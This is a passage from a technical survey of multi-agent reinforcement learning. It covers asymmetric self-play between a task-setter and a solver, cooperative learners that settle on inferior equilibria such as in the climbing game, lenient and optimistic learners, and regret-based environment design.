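Held, Florensa and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also criticised the scheme, warning that it could lead to biased exploration. Sukhbaatar and colleagues answered in a footnote. They wrote that Held and colleagues had called the scheme inherently unstable, and that the analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's policy relative to Alice's, "which is unlikely to happen in practice". This is a fair description of the test with the synthetic Bob. (The two critical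 papers have three authors in common.)

But the experimenters made the jump by hand, whereas a real Bob learns by small updates. There is also evidence that Alice can keep up with him. Sukhbaatar and colleagues followed one run in a grid world with a light switch, a key and a door. At first Alice touched none of them. Then she set tasks involving one object, then two, then three, and took longer and longer before handing over to Bob.

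However, Florensa and colleagues report that in their experiments Bob sometimes improved faster than Alice, and that she often got stuck as a result. This can happen because a small change to a network's parameters can greatly change what it can do. If Bob learns to get round one bend in a maze, he may suddenly be able to return from anywhere in the corridor behind it.

In 2022, Du and colleagues ran a test with a point mass that started in the middle of its arena. In one version, Alice earned 1 if Bob failed and 0 otherwise. Within the first 1,000 episodes, her goals converged on a single corner and stayed there. Bob learned to reach that corner but did poorly on new goals. When Alice instead received the negative of Bob's reward at every step, her goals were more varied. Nobody had changed Bob by hand in this experiment, so the improvement from a more informative reward supports the view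 that sparse rewards are part of the problem.

The same paper also tested task-setters on an artificial reward landscape that was flat except for one small peak. The peak moved slowly, by about one and a half times its width over 5,000 steps. A task-setter that learned from stored past rewards could not find the moving peak until those rewards were kept up to date. So a task-setter can lose track of a solver that changes gradually, although the cause here was outdated memory, not a vanished reward.

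"Inherently unstable" is still too strong. In a later version of their paper, Held and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", in open space and in a U-shaped maze. It beat training on random goals in both, though it did worse than their own method, which trains a separate network to propose goals of medium difficulty. The comparison favored the scheme because it didn't count Alice's practice, which took as many attempts as Bob's.

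Sukhbaatar and colleagues are right that a jump made by hand is little evidence of how often such jumps occur. But that does not settle the question of coverage. In their own swimmer experiment, Alice's range was narrow even though her hand-over points moved as Bob learned, so the narrowness was not simply a failure to keep up with him.

### Paying Alice for variety

The 2017 paper only proposed its remedy, which was to use several Alices and keep them different from one another. *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Sukhbaatar, Denton and colleagues, 2018) kept a single Alice and gave her an entropy bonus. It also made the games shorter. For the ant, Alice always took 50 steps and Bob had up to 70. If Bob succeeded, the next game began where the players had finished, with up to four games per episode.

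By the end of training, Alice was setting goals in all directions. The paper reports that a large entropy bonus was important for maintaining this variety. One Alice can therefore cover every direction if she is rewarded for variety, at least when her actions are divided into bins, as they were here.

Her goals lay in varied directions but were all fairly close, and Bob never travelled more than 0.7 units during self-play. He could go much further, though. His network first compressed each target into a short list of numbers, called a goal embedding, and then chose actions based on it. For the ant, the list had two numbers, which after training formed a rough map of the positions around it. When one of these embeddings was held fixed, Bob kept going in the matching direction for 6 units or more.

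The missing challenges did little harm here, because walking a long way west takes much the same skill as walking a short way west. A third policy, Charlie, then learned to steer Bob by sending him embeddings. On a task where the ant collects some objects and avoids others, Charlie and Bob earned an average reward of 0.5, while none of the comparison methods earned a positive reward.

An entropy bonus has drawbacks too. Du and colleagues found it crucial for most of their tasks, but removing it seemed to help on a walking task. In a ball-throwing task, their task-setter proposed only goals in the corners when it had neither the bonus nor a memory of past goals. They also found that drawing goals at random worked well for navigation and for moving objects, where most goals are about equally hard, and less well where some goals were much harder than others. Unlike the G-shaped maze, which rewarded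 the solver only for reaching the goal, most of their tasks rewarded it for getting closer, so it could learn even from a failed attempt.

### A robot arm that learns from Alice's demonstrations

OpenAI's *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest of these experiments, in which a simulated robot arm was trained to rearrange objects on a table. Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, and their final arrangement becomes the goal for Bob, who starts from the same initial arrangement. An episode contains up to five goals, and Bob's turns end at his first failure.

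Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails and 1 point for any valid goal, meaning that she has moved at least one object and none has fallen off the table. She loses 3 points if an object ends up outside the area the camera can see and the arm can reach. Bob earns 1 point for each object he puts in place and 5 more when the whole arrangement is right. In 20% of games, the players face earlier versions of each other, which helps prevent forgetting.

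The main addition is "Alice behavioural cloning". Whenever Bob fails, Alice's own sequence of actions is a worked solution to the goal, so the program gives it to Bob as a demonstration. It adds the following term to the quantity that Bob's training minimises, with a weight of 0.5:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{abc}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_B(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_B^{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g)},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\right)\right]$$

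Here a is the action that Alice took in state s on the way to goal g. The fraction is the probability that Bob's policy now gives that action, divided by the probability it gave when the program collected the data. Minimising the term makes Bob more likely to take Alice's action, but because of the clipping, raising the probability by more than 20% does not reduce the term further. Without this limit, the imitation sometimes changed Bob's policy so much at once that training became unstable. Bob copies Alice's actions only for goals he failed to reach, because she often reaches a state by accident or in a roundabout way, and he may already have a better solution for the goals he can reach.

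The authors tested Bob on tasks that were never part of his training. With one or two blocks, he learned to push, flip, pick up and stack. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed them one at a time:

| Part removed | Effect on the held-out block tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Alice | Bob fails every task |
| Clipping | Slightly slower learning on picking up and stacking, with some instability |
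| Restriction to goals Bob failed | Noticeable instability on flipping |
| Five goals per episode (one instead) | Much slower and less stable learning |

They also trained policies without self-play, directly on a mixture of the test tasks. With no curriculum, the policy learned nothing. With a curriculum that gradually moved the goals further away, it learned to push and flip a single block. Even with a full set of hand-designed curricula, it did not learn to pick up or stack blocks. Plappert and colleagues present this as evidence for the curriculum that Alice creates, but these policies had no demonstrations to copy, and Bob also failed everything when he had none. The comparison shows that Alice's tasks and demonstrations work well together, but not that her tasks alone beat a hand-designed curriculum.

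The larger version used camera images, up to ten objects of varied shapes and 256 graphics processors per policy, compared with one processor per policy for the block experiments. Each held-out task had 100 trials. The tasks included setting a table, placing chess pieces and solving a tangram puzzle. Bob had never seen the objects in any of them. The paper describes the success rates as decent for many of the tasks, but capturing rolling balls, building a rainbow from curved pieces and stacking more than three blocks in the right order remained difficult.

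### What imitation does for coverage

Imitation helps Bob with the challenges that Alice poses. The Bob described earlier reaches a target by a ten-step detour and gains nothing from trying only the first step of a three-step shortcut. If Alice took the shortcut and Bob fails to complete the challenge within the time limit, imitating her demonstration makes all three steps of the shortcut more likely at once. In the robot arm experiment, learning occurred only with imitation.

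Imitation does not directly help Bob with challenges that Alice never poses, because she never demonstrates them either. The experiment in which Alice's goals converged on one corner is good evidence of this, since Du and colleagues had copied the imitation method from the robot-arm work and Bob did learn to reach that corner. Imitation could still improve coverage indirectly by letting Bob catch up, so that Alice has to look for new challenges, but this only works if she can find them.

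The robot arm's Alice found a variety of goals, including lifting several blocks at once and building a tower and steadying it with the arm. Several features of the design may have helped. Each episode began with a random arrangement of objects, Alice chose each movement from 11 bins instead of a bell curve, and training included a small entropy bonus. Playing five goals in a row also let Alice build on earlier arrangements. Of these features, the researchers tested only the last by removing it. It may also help Bob, because his network has a memory and can learn about the objects from one goal to the next.

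The original time-based reward for Alice performed about as well as the simpler one. This suggests that comparing the players' times was not the main obstacle in this setting. Both rewards have the flat region that Florensa and colleagues worried about, since Alice gains little or nothing from a goal that Bob solves easily.

Plappert and colleagues paired Bobs and Alices from different stages of training, and found that later Alices set harder goals while later Bobs solved more of the goals set by any given Alice. This rules out the simplest kind of cycling, but it doesn't show how Bob does on goals that no Alice ever set. The held-out tasks do test such goals, though a failure on one of them is harder to interpret, because the task may have been too unlike Alice's goals or too difficult for the network.

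### An Alice that reads Bob's code

Robotics researchers continued to use these ideas. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) describes a version of the game in which Bob learns from Alice's trajectory and designers can penalise Alice for setting goals they consider undesirable. These penalties keep her away from useless or impossible goals, but they also make what Bob practises depend on the designers' idea of a good goal.

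*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, November 2026) keeps the names Alice and Bob but replaces the small policy updates. Bob is a language model that writes a program to control a robot. Alice is another language model, which reads the program and the records of its runs, looks for a weakness and proposes a new scene or task. Neither model's parameters change. Instead, Bob rewrites the program, and the system keeps the new version only if it does better on Alice's proposal and no worse on any of the earlier scenes.

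As an adversary, Alice keeps the task the same and changes the scene, for example by moving an object while the robot is working. Her score for a change is

$$U = (1 - s_0)\,\max(0,\; s_{\text{end}} - s_0),$$

where s₀ is the program's success rate on the changed scene before Bob works on it, and s_end is its success rate two cycles later. A scene that goes from 0% to 100% scores 1, and one that goes from 50% to 100% scores 0.25. A scene that Bob never improves on scores 0, so Alice has no incentive to set impossible tasks. She can also act as a collaborator, proposing related tasks and sharing a score with Bob.

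With an adversarial Alice, success on unfamiliar variations of simulated tasks rose by about 14 to 20 percent for three existing robot-programming systems. With a collaborative Alice, a program that Bob had refined on one task succeeded on 62.8% of attempts at related tasks, compared with 11.7% without her. On a real robot arm, programs developed entirely in simulation succeeded in 92.5% of trials on four new tasks, while the same system without Alice failed every time.

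This design avoids some of the problems that left the earlier Alices stuck. This Alice doesn't have to find a weakness through random actions, because she can spot one in Bob's code and propose a scene very different from her previous ones. She runs Bob's program on several candidate scenes and picks one where it fails. The check against earlier scenes also limits how much learning one task can damage performance on another. The two-target game had no way to prevent that damage.

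Coverage still depends on what Alice notices and which parts of a scene her tools let her change. The scoring rule can also limit coverage, because Yoo and colleagues bar Alice from proposing a type of variation again if Bob works on two of that type and she earns almost nothing from either. This saves effort on hopeless cases, but a weakness that Bob fails to fix in those two attempts can remain in the finished program.

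## Cooperating learners that reach an inferior equilibrium

Alice's and Bob's interests partly conflict because Alice gains when Bob is slow, but two players who always receive the same reward have no such conflict. If their policies are tables and every situation keeps occurring, sufficiently small policy updates by both players lead to a Nash equilibrium. But that equilibrium may give a much lower reward than the best one, even in a game with only two or three actions per player.

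### What a table guarantees

Small steps can reach an equilibrium because of a property called gradient domination. Agarwal and colleagues proved it for a single learner, and *Gradient play in stochastic games* extends it to several. For player 1 in a game of two, it is the inequality

$$J_1(\pi_1',\pi_2) - J_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;\le\; \max_s \frac{d'(s)}{d(s)} \;\cdot\; \max_{\bar\pi_1}\,(\bar\pi_1-\pi_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\pi_1} J_1(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

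π₁ and π₂ are the current policies, π₁′ is any other policy for player 1, and d and d′ are the visitation probabilities before and after player 1 switches to it. The left side is what player 1 gains from the switch if player 2's policy stays the same. The first factor on the right is the largest ratio by which the switch makes any situation more common. The second is the largest improvement that any change to player 1's table would bring if the gradient stayed constant.

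At a stationary point the gradient predicts no improvement, so the second factor is zero. If every situation occurs with positive probability, the first factor is finite, so the right side is zero. Player 1 then can't gain from any change of policy, large or small, and neither can player 2. This gives the paper's theorem that if every situation occurs under every pair of policies, the stationary points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

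A single learner has no π₂ to hold fixed, so the left side of the inequality covers every possible change, and a stationary point is a global optimum. With two learners, the left side covers only changes by one of them. In the left-right game from the first section (10 if both pick left, 5 if both pick right, otherwise 0), getting from right-right to left-left requires both players to change, which neither player's inequality covers.

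A single program that controlled both players, with one table entry for each pair of actions, would find the 10, but such a table grows quickly as players are added. Ten players with three actions each need 30 entries per situation if they have separate tables, but 59,049 if one program chooses for all of them.

The theorem describes the points where learning can stop, but doesn't show that learning reaches one. To show that, the paper uses Markov potential games. These games have a single function, the potential, that changes by the same amount as a player's reward whenever only that player changes its policy. Games with a shared reward are the simplest case, because the reward is the potential. In a potential game, each player's gradient is part of the gradient of the potential, so small simultaneous steps climb the potential and can't spiral outwards as they do in matching pennies.

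The paper proves that with exact gradients and a suitable step size, the players approach some Nash equilibrium. The bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε², where ε is the most a player could still gain by changing only its own policy. If the players must estimate their gradients from samples, the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64.

Which equilibrium they reach depends on where they start. In a strict equilibrium, each player would do worse by changing its strategy alone, and the paper proves that every strict equilibrium is a strict local maximum of the potential. Left-left and right-right are both strict, so both attract players who start nearby. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) proves that players who start close enough to any strict equilibrium, even an inferior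 one, will with high probability reach it in a finite number of updates, even if their gradients are noisy.

An equilibrium in which every action has positive probability is instead a saddle point, where some joint changes raise the reward and others lower it. In the left-right game, this is the equilibrium where each player picks left one time in three. If x and y are the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of left exceed one third, the reward is

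$$J = \tfrac{10}{3} + 15xy.$$

It rises if both players move in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions. For small steps, the pair ends at left-left if x + y starts above zero and at right-right if it starts below. If both starting probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, about 22% of starts lead to the worse equilibrium.

Much less is known when players do not share rewards. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) note in *NePPO* that convergence guarantees typically hold only for restricted classes such as two-player zero-sum and fully cooperative games. In other games, learning may never converge, and if it does, it is unclear in advance which equilibrium it will reach.

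### A safe reward of 5

Peshkin and colleagues studied a cooperative game in which the first agent begins by choosing between a safe branch and a risky one. The safe branch gives both agents a reward of 5 whatever they do next. In the risky branch, each agent picks action a or b without seeing the other's choice, and both receive 10 if the choices match and −10 if they don't.

Let r be the first agent's probability of taking the risky branch, and let x and y be the first and second agents' probabilities of picking a there. The expected reward (leaving out the discount, which scales both branches equally) is

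$$J = 5(1-r) + 10\,r\,(2x-1)(2y-1).$$

Suppose the first agent always takes the safe branch, so that r = 0. This is a best response whenever y is between 0.25 and 0.75. The most the first agent could get in the risky branch is 10 × |2y − 1|, by always picking whichever action the second agent picks more often. If y is 0.8, that is 6, and the first agent should switch. If y is 0.6, it is only 2, and the safe branch is better.

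The second agent can't raise its payoff on its own. It receives 5 for any value of y, because play never reaches the risky branch, where it would make its choice. The pair can therefore stay at an exact Nash equilibrium worth 5, although two other equilibria are worth 10.

The game also has resting points that are not Nash equilibria, even though both policies are tables. The theorem in *Gradient play in stochastic games* doesn't rule them out, because it requires every situation to occur, and at these points the risky branch has probability zero. Suppose r = 0, x = 0.5 and y = 1. The first agent could earn 10 by taking the risky branch and always picking a. But raising only r replaces a certain 5 with an average of 0 whenever the agent takes the risky branch, and changing only x has no effect on the reward. A small change to both also lowers the reward, which drops from 5 to 4.952 with r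 = 0.01 and x = 0.51.

Peshkin and colleagues use the two-peaked reward mentioned in the first section to prove that some local optima are not Nash equilibria. Each player has a single parameter, w₁ for player 1 and w₂ for player 2. When w₂ = c, the reward has a low peak at w₁ = a and a higher one at w₁ = b, and c is player 2's best choice at either peak. At (a, c), player 2 can't gain by changing w₂, and player 1 can gain only by jumping across the dip to b.

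In their experiment on the coordination game, however, the learners avoided the inferior equilibrium, and all ten runs finished with a reward close to 10. A sample run first moved towards the equilibrium worth 5 but then turned away from it. The agents used softmax policies with a learning rate of 0.003 and a discount factor of 0.99.

They escaped because a softmax policy never makes a probability exactly zero. The first agent still took the risky branch occasionally, which gave both agents a slight reason to coordinate there. The updates in the risky branch shrink as r falls, but with exact gradients r falls only roughly as 1/t, where t is the amount of training. Because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no limit, the small updates can still add up to a large change. Near fifty-fifty, the agents' shared preference for one action grows roughly as the square root of t, so it needs about a hundred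 times as much training to grow tenfold. Once (2x − 1)(2y − 1) exceeds one half, the risky branch is worth more than 5 and r starts to rise again.

A table that stores the probabilities directly would do worse here. The gradient for r is about −5 near the start, so with a step size of 0.01, r would fall from 0.5 to exactly 0 in about ten steps. After that, the risky branch would never occur and learning would stop. The softmax slowed learning in the side passage that Alice neglected, but here it kept r above 0, so the pair could recover.

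Peshkin and colleagues also trained two agents to play soccer on a small grid. In informal tests against a defender and more than two attackers, the agents usually ran to the front of their own goal and stayed there. This could be an inferior equilibrium or the best a team of two can do when outnumbered. Computing the best policy for this kind of game is impractical.

### The climbing game

In the coordination game, the agents had to keep visiting the risky branch. Learners can miss the best outcome even when every combination of actions comes up often. The standard example is the climbing game of Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, which *QSIM* (2026) still uses to test whether learners can escape a local optimum. Both players receive the number in the matching cell:

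| | A plays a₀ | A plays a₁ | A plays a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B plays b₀ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays b₁ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays b₂ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

There are two deterministic equilibria, a₀b₀ with a reward of 11 and a₁b₁ with a reward of 7. Suppose both players start by picking actions at random with equal probability. A's three actions then have these average rewards:

- a₀: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
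- a₁: (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 = −7.67
- a₂: (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 3.67

For B, b₀ averages −6.33, b₁ averages −5.67 and b₂ averages 1.67. Both players therefore move towards their third action. The more they do so, the less often they play a₀ and b₀ together, which is the only way either player could learn what these actions can earn.

In relative overgeneralisation, cooperating learners reach an inferior equilibrium because each judges an action by its average reward over the partner's current behaviour. They therefore prefer an action that gives a tolerable reward whatever the partner does to one that gives an excellent reward only when the partner plays the matching action.

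The players don't stay at a₂b₂, because it isn't an equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier plotted a run of about 2,500 rounds in which B learned that b₁ earns 6 against a₂ and switched to it. A then learned that a₁ earns 7 against b₁ and switched too. At a₁b₁ neither player could gain by changing alone, and they stayed there. These learners used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's average payoff, but a policy gradient depends on the same averages.

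If B plays b₀ with probability z and b₁ otherwise, a₀ earns A an average of 41z − 30 and a₂ earns 6 − 6z, so A prefers a₀ only if z is above about 0.77. B needs A to play a₀ with similarly high probability before it will play b₀, so neither has a reason to switch first.

Even if both players moved together, they would have to cross a deep valley. Suppose they start at a₁b₁ and each shifts a share z of its probability to its first action. The reward is

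$$J = 7 - 74z + 78z^2.$$

If each player picks its first action with probability z, their expected reward falls to about −10.6 when z is near one half and doesn't get back to 7 until z is about 0.95. The reward drops because the players choose independently and receive −30 whenever only one of them picks its first action. A program that controlled both players could shift probability directly from the pair a₁b₁ to a₀b₀, and its expected reward would rise steadily from 7 to 11.

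### Knowing about the 11 isn't enough

Claus and Boutilier tested whether players fail because they don't know what each combination of actions is worth. Their "joint action learners" observed the partner's actions and learned the reward for every combination, but did hardly any better than learners that ignored the partner. A joint action learner that has learned that a₀b₀ gives a reward of 11 still weights that reward by how often the partner has played b₀.

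Modern methods often use a centralised critic, a network that takes every player's actions as input during training and estimates how good the combination is. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero et al., 2024) proves that such a critic gives each player the same expected gradient as a critic based only on that player's actions, as long as both are accurate, and that it has at least as much sampling noise. The update for a₀ therefore still averages over the partner's actions.

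They ran each method 50 times on the climbing game, and both settled on a₂b₂, which pays 5. Since B could earn 6 there by switching to b₁, these runs had probably stalled before reaching an equilibrium. With softmax policies, B's update towards b₁ is tiny once b₁ has become rare. A controller that chose both actions together always found the 11. (Lyu and colleagues also write, citing Peshkin and colleagues, that a local optimum is guaranteed to be a Nash equilibrium. The earlier paper proves that some are not.)

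Peshkin and colleagues had already shown why training the players together changes so little. If the players choose independently, their separate gradient steps are identical to those of a central program that adjusts both policies at once. Joint training helps only if the policy can link the two choices. In their example, the best diet is vodka with pickles at 10% of meals and milk with cereal at 90%. If one player picks the drink and the other independently picks the food, each can match these proportions, but 18% of meals will then be vodka with cereal or milk with pickles.

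### One policy for the whole team

Teams of similar agents often use parameter sharing, where all the agents follow a single policy and each agent's experience improves the same network. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves a result for players that share a policy, have the same reward and have interchangeable roles. If no small change to the shared policy raises the reward, then no player can gain by changing its own policy alone, even by a large amount.

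The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the shared policy is a local optimum, but one player could gain an amount g by switching to some action. We shift a small probability ε to that action in the policy all players share. With two players and ε = 0.01, the chance that exactly one of them switches is 1.98%, and the chance that both do is 0.01%. The first case gains g on average. The second might bring a loss, but it becomes negligible in comparison as ε shrinks. A small change to the shared policy would therefore raise the reward, which contradicts the assumption that the policy is a local optimum.

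"Global" in the title refers to the size of the changes a player might try, not to the highest available reward. Right-right in the left-right game is both a local optimum in shared policies and a Nash equilibrium, but its reward is half that of left-left. Emmons and colleagues point out that once a team has trained a shared policy to a local optimum, the reward can rise only if at least two members change their policies.

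The main example has two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The reward is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. With a shared policy, the best they can do is for each to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because its choice makes no difference while the other is tossing a coin. But if one leans slightly towards home and the other slightly towards work, the average reward rises.

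The paper shows that this kind of instability is general. Except in certain degenerate games, a locally optimal shared policy must be deterministic to remain locally optimal when players can use different policies. The researchers generated games with two to five players and two to five actions to see how often this matters. Depending on the size of the game, the best shared policy they found was randomized, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of games with random payoffs. It was always stable in games that reward everyone for choosing the same action.

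Instability can be useful during training. If the taxis stop sharing a policy, any small difference between them will grow until they serve different groups and earn 2, instead of the 1.5 they are stuck at while sharing.

The loss can be much larger in bigger teams. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game with an even number of agents, n, each choosing 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and otherwise earns nothing. Separate policies can earn 1 every time. If a shared policy chooses 1 with probability θ, its expected reward is

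$$2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2},$$

which is highest at θ = ½, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. For two agents, this is half of the best reward. For ten, it is about 0.2%. The coin-tossing policy is also a Nash equilibrium, since one agent can't change the odds while the other nine toss coins.

This bound applies to agents that all receive the same observation. If the network also receives each agent's number as an input, it can represent different behaviour for the two halves of the team, but training must still reach that behaviour through small policy updates.

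Sharing a policy reduces the reward much less in some games. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that earn 1 if they all play a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one plays b and the rest play c. A shared policy can produce the second outcome at most 39% of the time, so always playing a is better. That policy earns almost as much as the second outcome and is also stable. Emmons and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which parameter sharing was crucial for learning the best way to communicate.

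Emmons and colleagues' result doesn't cover every kind of policy. Their proof requires moving a tiny amount of probability to a single action, which is impossible with a bell-curve policy like Alice's in the G-shaped maze. A neural network may not be able to make that change in one situation without also changing the policy in others.

Kuba and colleagues' method gives each agent separate parameters and updates the agents one after another. They motivate it with a game in which each of two agents picks a number and the reward is the product of the two numbers. The agents' average choices start at −0.25 and 0.25, and each update can move an average by up to 1. If both agents update at once, the first goes up to 0.75 because its partner's average is positive, and the second goes down to −0.75 because its partner's is negative. The expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.56. If the second agent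 instead updates after the first, its partner's average is already positive, so it goes up to 1.25 and the expected reward rises to 0.94.

Updating in turn prevents this kind of collision, as do small enough simultaneous steps. But updating in turn doesn't get a pair out of an inferior equilibrium. At a₁b₁ in the climbing game, neither player can improve the payoff by changing only its own action, whoever goes first.

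### Restarts and randomness

The simplest remedy is to train several times from different starting points and keep the best result. This works for shared rewards because an inferior equilibrium gives a visibly lower reward than a better one, whereas Alice and Bob's two equilibria on the slope gave the same reward. In Emmons and colleagues' experiments, a single run found the best known shared policy between 24% and 93% of the time, depending on the game. The best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time.

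Restarts help less if all the starting points have the same bias. A neural network usually begins with nearly equal probabilities for all actions, and in the climbing game this starting point leads learners away from the best joint action, which has a reward of 11.

An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, has opposite effects in the two games. In the coordination game, it keeps the risky branch in use. While the agents still choose at random there, the branch is worth 0 and the safe one is worth 5, so a bonus of weight τ holds the first agent's probability of taking the risk at

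$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{5/\tau}}.$$

With a weight of 1, r stays at about 0.7%, and the agents can keep learning to coordinate at a steady rate. With a weight of 0.1, r is about 2 × 10⁻²², which is too small to help in practice.

In the climbing game, more randomness makes the best action look worse. Claus and Boutilier's experiment tests this well, although they didn't describe it in these terms. Their learners chose each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is a "temperature". This is the policy that maximises the average value plus T times the entropy. T started at 10,000, which makes play almost perfectly random, and gradually fell. The exploration helped B discover b₁, which raised the pair's payoff from 5 to 7. But it also meant that when one learner played a₀ or b₀, the other usually didn't play the matching action.

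### Optimistic and lenient learners

To do well in the climbing game, a player must avoid undervaluing an action because of its partner's mistakes. One way is to score each action by the highest reward it has produced. A's actions then score 11, 7 and 6, and B's score 11, 7 and 5, so both players choose their first action and earn 11.

Optimistic learning fails when two equilibria are equally good. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game gives 10 for a₀b₀ or a₂b₂, 2 for a₁b₁, a penalty k for a₀b₂ or a₂b₀, and 0 otherwise. Against a random partner, a₀ averages (10 + k)/3 and a₁ averages 2/3, so if k is below −8, ordinary learners initially favor a₁, which leads to the worst equilibrium. Optimistic learners avoid a₁, but they have no basis for choosing between a₀ and a₂, which both score 10. In the experiment with k = −10, they did poorly because the two learners kept choosing different ones.

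Ordinary learners sometimes reached an equilibrium worth 10 and sometimes one worth 2. Two variants reached an equilibrium worth 10 every time. One multiplies an action's best reward by the estimated probability that the partner will play the matching action. The other takes a weighted average of an action's best reward and its expected reward, and with equal weights it lost less reward while learning than the first variant did.

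The right amount of optimism depends on the game. In the climbing game with a random partner, weighting the best and average rewards equally gives a₀ a score of 2.33 and a₂ a score of 4.83, so A prefers a₂. A prefers a₀ only if the best reward gets more than two thirds of the weight.

Lenient learners are a gentler version. They ignore many of the low rewards early in training and fewer of them later. A simple way to be lenient is to try an action several times and learn only from the best result. The effect on the climbing game is easy to calculate for a random partner:

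| Action | Average reward | Average of the best of three tries | Best possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | −6.33 | 6.63 | 11 |
| a₁ | −7.67 | 3.81 | 7 |
| a₂ | 3.67 | 5.52 | 6 |
| b₀ | −6.33 | 6.63 | 11 |
| b₁ | −5.67 | 5.37 | 7 |
| b₂ | 1.67 | 3.52 | 5 |

With three tries, both players prefer their first action. With two tries, a₀ scores 2.78 and a₂ scores 5, so A would still choose a₂.

Leniency has to fade because a learner can't distinguish a partner's mistake from bad luck. Suppose A had a fourth action that gave a reward of 20 one time in three and −20 otherwise, whatever B did. Its average is −6.67, but the best of three tries averages 8.15, so a lenient A would rate it above every other action. If A becomes less lenient later, its estimate will fall toward the true average and it will stop choosing that action. A will still rate a₀ highly, provided that B has by then learned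 to play b₀ reliably.

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this idea from early Q-learning methods to recent optimistic versions of policy gradient training. It points out that these methods have usually relied on ad hoc devices, such as learning faster from good surprises than from bad ones, and it looks for a firmer basis in the theory of risk-seeking decisions. The gamble above suggests why this connection makes sense, since ignoring bad outcomes is the same as liking risk, whether the risk comes from the partner or the environment.

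### Linking the players' choices

Another remedy is to let the players' choices depend on each other during training. *AgentMixer* (2024) trains a joint policy that can correlate the agents' actions, then derives separate policies that the agents can use on their own. In the climbing game, only AgentMixer and a method in which the second agent sees the first agent's action before choosing avoided a local optimum. The other methods tested all stopped at one, even though they used centralised value estimates. This fits the result of Lyu and colleagues that a joint policy helps but a joint critic alone is not enough.

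Players can also link their choices by reading each other's policies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses short programs as policies and prints the final pair from one run of the climbing game. Both programs always play the action that leads to 11, and each includes a comment that the other has committed to the same action and that matching it is the best response. Rewriting a program can change an action's probability from 0 to 1 at once, so the players don't have to cross the valley between 7 and 11. A single run doesn't show how reliably this happens. Two programs committed to a₁b₁ would also be best responses to each other, so one player still has to offer the better action first.

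## A designer of training levels and its student

Alice can only set tasks she can do herself, in an environment somebody else built. In unsupervised environment design, people leave some features of the environment open, such as the walls of a maze or the slope of a terrain, and the task-setter is a learned designer that fills them in. Each completed version is called a "level". The solver, called the student, trains on these levels and should then be able to handle levels it has never seen.

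Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "unsupervised environment design" and a method called PAIRED in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They proved that the student has a good policy at equilibrium. Two of PAIRED's three players share a reward, so the problems of cooperating learners also arise here.

### Failure and regret as rewards

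Rewarding a designer when the student fails causes problems, though it is the obvious scheme. For example, in the mazes that Dennis and colleagues used, a student that reaches the goal at step M of an episode of at most T steps receives a reward of 1 − 0.9M/T, and a student that never reaches it receives 0. Suppose T is 250, and the student can cross an open room but can't yet find its way around walls.

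| Level | Best possible reward | Student's reward | Designer's reward if paid for failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, goal 10 steps away | 0.964 | 0.964 | −0.964 | 0 |
| Maze, goal 25 steps away | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Maze, goal 100 steps away | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded for the student's failure at first gets the same reward from each of the last three levels. Once the student solves the 25-step maze one time in ten, that maze gives the designer a reward of −0.091, while the level with the walled-in goal still gives 0. The designer therefore shifts towards impossible levels, from which the student learns nothing.

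Regret is the highest reward any policy could earn on a level minus the reward the student earns there. An impossible level has a regret of 0 because no policy could do better than the student. The 25-step maze has more regret than the 100-step maze, so a designer rewarded for regret starts with the easier maze, much as Alice tends to choose the nearest state that Bob can't reach.

A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart, and some policy succeeds on every solvable level, then a minimax regret policy does too. Training on random levels doesn't guarantee this. In their example, a cautious policy earns 75 on each of five levels, and five risky policies each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. The risky policies have a higher average (80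 against 75), but their worst regret is 100, while the cautious policy's is 25.

The example only works if policies don't randomise. A policy that picks one of the five risky policies at random in each episode averages 80 on every level. Its worst regret is therefore 20, which is lower than the cautious policy's, although it fails a fifth of its attempts.

### One round of PAIRED

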